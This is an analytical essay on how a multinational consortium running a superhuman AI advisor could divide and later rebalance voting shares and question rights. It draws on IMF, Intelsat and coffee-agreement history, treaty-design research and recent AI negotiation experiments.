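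Members can't divide control over what may be asked in the same way, because a topic is either allowed or forbidden. They might all agree to ban questions about making biological weapons, but they would find it much harder to agree on whether a defence ministry may ask how a blockade would affect its neighbour's food supply. If India could forbid questions about Kashmir, or China questions about Taiwan, each would have something close to a Security Council veto and would defend it just as hard. If the members decided such cases by simple majority, a member with 52 percent of the votes would decide them alone.

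Secrecy may be the hardest of the three. A finance ministry considering a devaluation can't let other governments see its question, because they could sell the currency before it acted. So it will ask only if its questions are private. But privacy would also let another member ask how to exploit that ministry's weaknesses without the ministry ever finding out. The consortium could let inspectors see the topic of each question but not its text, or seal the records for some years. Either rule would depend on the state hosting the computers, which might be able to read everything regardless of voting shares.

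These rights can be allocated separately. Mikesell thought the IMF's founders could have used a separate quota for each purpose. An advisor consortium could likewise let a member ask many questions but give it little say over the rules, or the reverse. A small state might be content with ten questions a day for decades if it could be sure that nobody else was reading them.

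## How could an AI advisor consortium change its founding shares later?

Members of an advisor consortium would be bargaining over control of a system that could help them bargain. A large IMF quota doesn't help a finance ministry work out what Belgium would settle for, but a founder with good access to a superhuman advisor could ask it what other members would settle for, which of them would hold out, and what they might accept instead of votes. If that founder also decided who else could question the advisor, the other members would have to negotiate without the same help.

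Nobody has tested this with governments, let alone with a superhuman advisor, but some small experiments are relevant. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the AI company's employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings for them. In two of the four runs, each person's agent was randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more on average and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken folding bicycle sold for $38 with Haiku as the seller's agent and $65 with Opus. Yet the employees rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, so people with the weaker agent did worse without noticing.

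*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) also found uneven results when flagship models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained with one another as buyers and sellers. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues told AI negotiators what the other side wanted. The agents understood this accurately and early, but they did not reliably get better deals, and the opening offers largely determined the final terms.

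Votes in an international body are very different from second-hand bicycles, so applying the findings to them is an inference. Diplomats have months to prepare, and the smaller members would presumably have some access to the advisor too. But the weakness that Cosentino and colleagues found is unlikely to last in a system that can answer questions better than any human expert, since a founder could ask it what to offer as well as what the others want.

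A consortium could forbid questions about its own shares, but the ban would be hard to police because a member could ask about Japanese attitudes to sharing costs, for example, without mentioning votes. Giving every member the same allowance of private questions during a renegotiation, whatever its share, would probably work better.

### Fewer ways out, and less time

A member that left a consortium like the one Forethought describes would have to do without the most advanced AI, because members would have promised not to train a rival system.

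Bowen, Lammert and Levkun (2025), in *Dynamics of Risky Agreements*, offer a model that helps to show what this would do. Two parties join an agreement that favours one of them, but neither knows which. Either can leave at any time for a safe payoff, which ends the agreement for both. In the simplest version, where the two parties are alike, each stays as long as:

chance of being the favoured party × value of a favourable agreement ≥ value of leaving

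Suppose leaving is worth 30 percent as much as a favourable agreement. Each party then needs at least a 30 percent chance of being the favoured one to stay, so the agreement lasts only while the first party's chance is between 30 and 70 percent. If a monopoly on advanced AI cut the value of leaving to 5 percent, both parties would accept a chance as low as 5 percent. The consortium would be more stable, but the favoured founder would have less reason to offer anyone a larger share. These percentages are illustrative, and applying the model to AI is an inference.

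Smaller members would probably anticipate this. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* reports that the more unequal an organisation's founding members are, the more likely its treaty is to contain veto rights or exit clauses. Vetoes and exit clauses act as substitutes, so members with a veto need an exit less. If the right to leave an advisor consortium were nearly worthless, its smaller members would have good reason to demand vetoes instead. If those vetoes covered changes to the shares, the smaller members would make rebalancing harder for themselves.

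Delay would also cost more than it does at the IMF, where the 2010 reform took five years to come into force. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests of AI into one index, on which the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, five years would bring:

5 × 14 = 70 points

On the same index, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 126, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 162, which is 36 points higher. If the trend held, scores would rise by nearly twice that much during a delay as long as the IMF's. The index measures performance on tests, not what a vote in a consortium would be worth. But members could easily spend five years approving shares designed for an AI system they had since replaced several times.

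### Agreeing before anyone knows who will gain

Uncertainty about AI might also make flexible terms easier to agree on. In the random sample of treaties behind *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of political scientist Barbara Koremenos's 2016 book, the typical agreement has an end date, as do more than 80 percent of economic ones. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), she finds that states use end dates more when the future is uncertain and when they are averse to risk, and less when renegotiation is harder. The future of a consortium running an unprecedented AI would surely be uncertain.

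Her 2001 article *Loosening the Ties that Bind* compares an agreement to a product that people can judge only by using it. States sign for a limited period, see who gains, and then adjust the division. In that model, states learn about the agreement but their bargaining power stays the same. An AI advisor might change both what they know and their bargaining power. If it made its main user much stronger, the others would have to renegotiate from a weaker position, and a fixed schedule agreed at the founding would have served them better than a promise to renegotiate.

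An advisor could also end the uncertainty by predicting who would gain from each clause. A founder told it would lose might refuse terms it would have accepted a year earlier. Members who want flexible rules should therefore probably sign them before the advisor works well. Similarly, Bowen and colleagues conclude that slow judgments and ambiguous wording can sometimes help in agreements generally, because the parties stay in the agreement longer.

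The same ability might help members find a deal they would otherwise miss. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a neutral AI mediator that receives each side's private position and searches for terms that all of them would accept. Suppose a founder cares most about keeping the data centres on its own soil, while the other members care most about keeping their questions secret. The founder might trade votes for a guarantee about the data centres, but neither side wants to reveal its priorities first. A mediator could propose the exchange without revealing either side's priorities.

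Forethought admits that the security needed for high-stakes negotiations isn't available yet, and that parties will sometimes gain by misleading the mediator. It also imagines AI tools that look for weaknesses in a charter before anyone signs it. Members with such a tool could exploit the weaknesses instead of fixing them if other members lacked one. At a founding, the state that hosts the most capable models would probably have the best tool.

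### Shares that expire

The best evidence for expiry clauses comes from a 1962 agreement between coffee exporting and importing countries to limit exports in order to raise and steady the price. Each exporter received a quota, and its share of the quotas also determined its votes. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African countries, whose production was growing fast, wanted shares that could change. According to Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, the dispute would have been "intractable" without an end date. Exporters could accept the shares for a few years because they could renegotiate them afterwards.

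Members of the International Coffee Agreement changed the distribution of export quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. The share held by Brazil, the largest exporter, fell from 39.2 percent in the 1962 agreement to 30.8 percent in the 1983 agreement. Koremenos (2002), in *Can Cooperation Survive Changes in Bargaining Power?*, uses coffee to argue that well-chosen clauses on duration and renegotiation can sustain cooperation when power shifts unpredictably.

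Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that states bargain harder and hold out longer when they expect to live with the result for a long time. Founding members would therefore have less reason to hold out for a larger share if shares lasted five years than if they were permanent.

The coffee quotas eventually collapsed. Pichop and Kemegue (2006) conclude in *International Coffee Agreement* that the agreement adjusted to changes but failed because some countries stayed out and members wanted different things. Koremenos argues instead that the cartel had served its purpose, since prices had steadied and the Cold War, which had led the United States to join, was over. Both accounts fit the claim that expiry allowed the shares to change. They differ on whether such an agreement can be relied on to last, which matters more for an AI than for coffee.

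Intelsat, the satellite consortium, shows how easily a founder can weaken an end date. Its interim terms had a deadline, but they stayed in force until members replaced them, so the United States kept its majority for three extra years. In an advisor consortium, the founding shares would have to lapse on the end date even if members hadn't agreed on new ones, and the lapse would have to leave the largest founder worse off. If the whole consortium closed, a founder with the best engineers and half the computers might welcome that. If every member instead had an equal vote until they agreed on new shares, a founder with 52 percent in a group of nine would drop to 11 percent and would want a deal quickly.

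A majority could also use the renewal to make the shares permanent. States first agreed to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for 25 years, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. The treaty recognises five states as nuclear powers, the same five that are permanent members of the Security Council, and the extension left that status with no expiry date. An advisor consortium could guard against this by allowing only fixed-term renewals.

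### A formula that members have to stop

Since 1929, seats in the US House of Representatives have moved after each census unless Congress passes a different plan. Copying this rule directly would fail in a consortium where one founder held 52 percent of the votes, because that founder's majority could stop every change. If stopping a change took two-thirds of the votes, the founder would need another 14.7 percentage points. In Forethought's plan, that would require support from nearly all of the eight smaller founders.

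Here is an illustration. A founder holds 52 percent, the formula gives it 30 percent, and a fifth of the remaining gap closes each year:

new share = old share − (old share − 30) / 5

| Year | The formula applies automatically | The founder must consent, and refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| 1 | 47.6% | 52.0% |
| 2 | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| 3 | 41.3% | 52.0% |
| 4 | 39.0% | 52.0% |
| 5 | 37.2% | 52.0% |

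Under the automatic rule, the founder would lose its majority in the first year and would have given up 14.8 of the 22 points after five years. It could still block decisions that need two-thirds of the votes until the ninth year, when its share would fall to just under 33 percent. It would therefore have a long time to adjust to losing its veto.

The founder might consent to a cut under the other rule, but the other members would have to offer it something in return. It would also have reason to fight a single cut from 52 to 30 percent, or any cut that ended its majority. The automatic schedule never cuts the share by more than 4.4 percentage points at a time, but a founder that looked ahead would judge the whole schedule before joining. It might accept the schedule if the alternative was to pay for the project alone.

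A founder could defeat the rule through the numbers that go into it. In this example the formula's figure stays at 30 percent, but if it depended on national output and the advisor made the founder much richer, the figure would rise. Suppose it jumped to 60 percent after the third year. The founder's share would then go up instead of down:

41.3 + (60 − 41.3) / 5 = 45.0 percent

That would reward the member that had already gained most from the advisor. A ceiling on any one member's share would limit this problem. It would also help with Forethought's reason for fixed votes, a similar worry about countries multiplying their populations.

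The founder could also choose a formula that suits itself. Raymond Mikesell needed four days with a desk calculator to find an IMF formula that gave the results his superiors wanted. An AI advisor could try millions of formulas and write a respectable justification for the one that favored the founder most. Members could reduce this risk by agreeing on the formula before anyone had an advisor capable of this, and by publishing what share it would give each of them in several possible futures.

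Finally, a founder could stop anyone from doing the calculation. The World Trade Organization set up its Appellate Body in 1995 to give final rulings on trade disputes. Bowen and colleagues recount that the United States learned over time that the body's rulings went against American use of special tariffs, and disabled it in 2019. It did so by blocking the appointment of new judges, without leaving the organisation. A founder might likewise refuse to appoint the statisticians who apply the formula. The charter would need a fallback, such as continuing the schedule with the last published figures.

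### Blocking shares, criteria and reserved shares

At the IMF, a threshold of 85 percent gives the United States a veto with 16.5 percent of the votes. In the consortium, a founder with 52 percent could block a change in shares even if the threshold were lowered to a simple majority, because the other members would have only 48 percent. The consortium would have to count votes differently when it decided about shares. It might cap every member at 30 percent for those decisions and divide the excess among the rest, much as Intelsat's board did with its cap of 40 percent. The other members would then have 70 percent, enough for a two-thirds majority without the largest founder.

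But the founder would need only about 3.4 more points to block them. No country can block a new issue of World Bank shares by itself, yet members' shares have barely changed because enough members stand to lose. The founder of an advisor consortium could also offer an ally more access to the advisor, which would be unusually attractive. A small state that now gets ten questions a day might vote against a reallocation in return for fifty. Members could make such deals harder by requiring that question allowances change only by a published rule, though a promise to share answers privately would be hard to detect.

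Criteria for seats would let countries join without anyone rewriting the list of members. A consortium might, for example, reserve a seat for each country that supplied at least a tenth of its computing power or made equipment essential to its computers. These criteria are easier to measure than the "most advanced" test under which the International Atomic Energy Agency's board once replaced South Africa with Egypt. A powerful founder could still choose a criterion that only it met, or keep others from meeting the criterion, for example by refusing to sell them chips. Under Forethought's draft, the right to buy the best chips comes with membership, so the consortium would partly decide which countries could qualify.

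The members could ask the advisor to judge who met the criteria. But they would first have to agree on who controlled its instructions, and that control is much of what they would be voting on. A separate panel whose members no single founder could remove would be slower but easier to trust.

Setting shares aside for later members avoids taking any from the founders, whereas Intelsat's interim agreement diluted existing members by letting newcomers acquire up to 17 percent of the quotas. Forethought would keep 23 percent of the equity unsold at first and release it in stages to pay for successive rounds of training. But under its draft, companies could also buy these shares, and those worth more than $1 trillion would be invited to become members, though no company would get votes. If American companies bought the whole reserve, no new country could buy voting shares, and the United States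 would keep its dominance within the rules.

A reserve would therefore need to be open only to governments, and its unsold votes would have to count in the total so that the founders didn't control them by default. Price matters too, because if the consortium succeeded, a country that could afford one percent at the founding might be unable to afford the same share ten years later. Selling at the founding price plus interest would fix that, but the founders could fairly object that they paid when the project might have failed, while latecomers would be buying only after they knew it had worked. Members might compromise by selling votes at the old price and rights to the profits at the current one.

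### Getting approval at home only once

An automatic schedule would achieve little if parliaments had to approve every step. The US government voted for the IMF's 2010 reform, then waited five years for Congress to approve it. In an advisor consortium, each legislature could approve the full schedule when it ratified the founding treaty. EU members approved the Lisbon Treaty once, and their voting weights now change every year.

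Legislators would be giving up control over losses they couldn't foresee, which is a serious objection in a democracy. They might accept a limited commitment more readily. A parliament could approve in advance any change of up to five percentage points a year, with a floor of 30 percent for its own country, and keep the right to vote on anything larger. Every step in the illustration would fit within those limits.

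A determined government could still block a change it had approved in advance. A later Congress could pass a law forbidding American officials to carry out the next step, and American courts would apply that law over the treaty. But the change would go ahead unless Congress acted. Congressional leaders delayed the IMF reform largely by leaving it out of bills, whereas stopping a scheduled change would take majorities in both houses and, normally, the president's signature.

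Share changes should also take effect separately from other reforms. By 2015 the other IMF members' quota increases were held up by Congress only because American negotiators had insisted on linking them to an amendment about the Executive Board.

Separating share changes from other reforms could make deals harder, because packages let members trade one change for another. In 1976, the United States accepted a smaller IMF share in return for a higher threshold for amendments. Members can still make such trades if they negotiate everything together but let each part take effect as soon as it has enough support. A founder with a majority could then try to link the parts again informally. Under Forethought's draft, it could probably decide the ordinary budget alone, so it might refuse to pay for new computers until the others dropped a change in shares. To prevent this, the charter could keep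 the previous year's budget in force until members agreed on a new one.

### If the founder leaves or takes the system

All of these clauses assume that the largest founder would rather lose some votes than break up the consortium. That is reasonable for the IMF, where the United States has given up nearly half of its founding share and remained a member. The assumption is less safe for an AI advisor consortium, because a founder that left with a working copy of the advisor could keep almost everything it wanted from membership.

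Forethought's plan includes defences against this, including model weights that are encrypted and stored in separate parts, and switches that would let each founder shut down the data centres. It would also place half of the computing power outside the United States. But the computers have to use the weights to answer questions, so a government with soldiers in the building might find a way to copy them.

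A shutdown switch is also a poor way to enforce a small cut in a founder's share. Canada might use it to stop a military takeover, but would be very unlikely to switch off its own best source of advice because the United States had refused to let its share fall from 52 to 47.6 percent. The consortium would need smaller penalties for smaller offences, such as cutting the founder's question allowance each month until the change took effect, or refusing to answer its questions at the data centres abroad. These penalties are inferred from the design of the proposals, and they would work only if the founder couldn't replace the lost answers at home.

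Other countries would have some leverage outside the charter. Forethought suggests that they could withhold chipmaking equipment, close their markets to American AI products, stop their citizens from working on American projects or start a programme of their own. It argues that these threats might not need to be especially credible, because its plan requires so little of the United States. Cutting the American share from 52 to 30 percent would be a much larger concession, so the threats would have to be more credible.

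These threats would also weaken as the founder learned to make its own chips and as the advisor improved. In the illustration, the founder loses 4.4 points in the first year but only 1.8 in the fifth. Larger early losses suit a weakening threat, because most of the votes would move while the founder still depended on the others.
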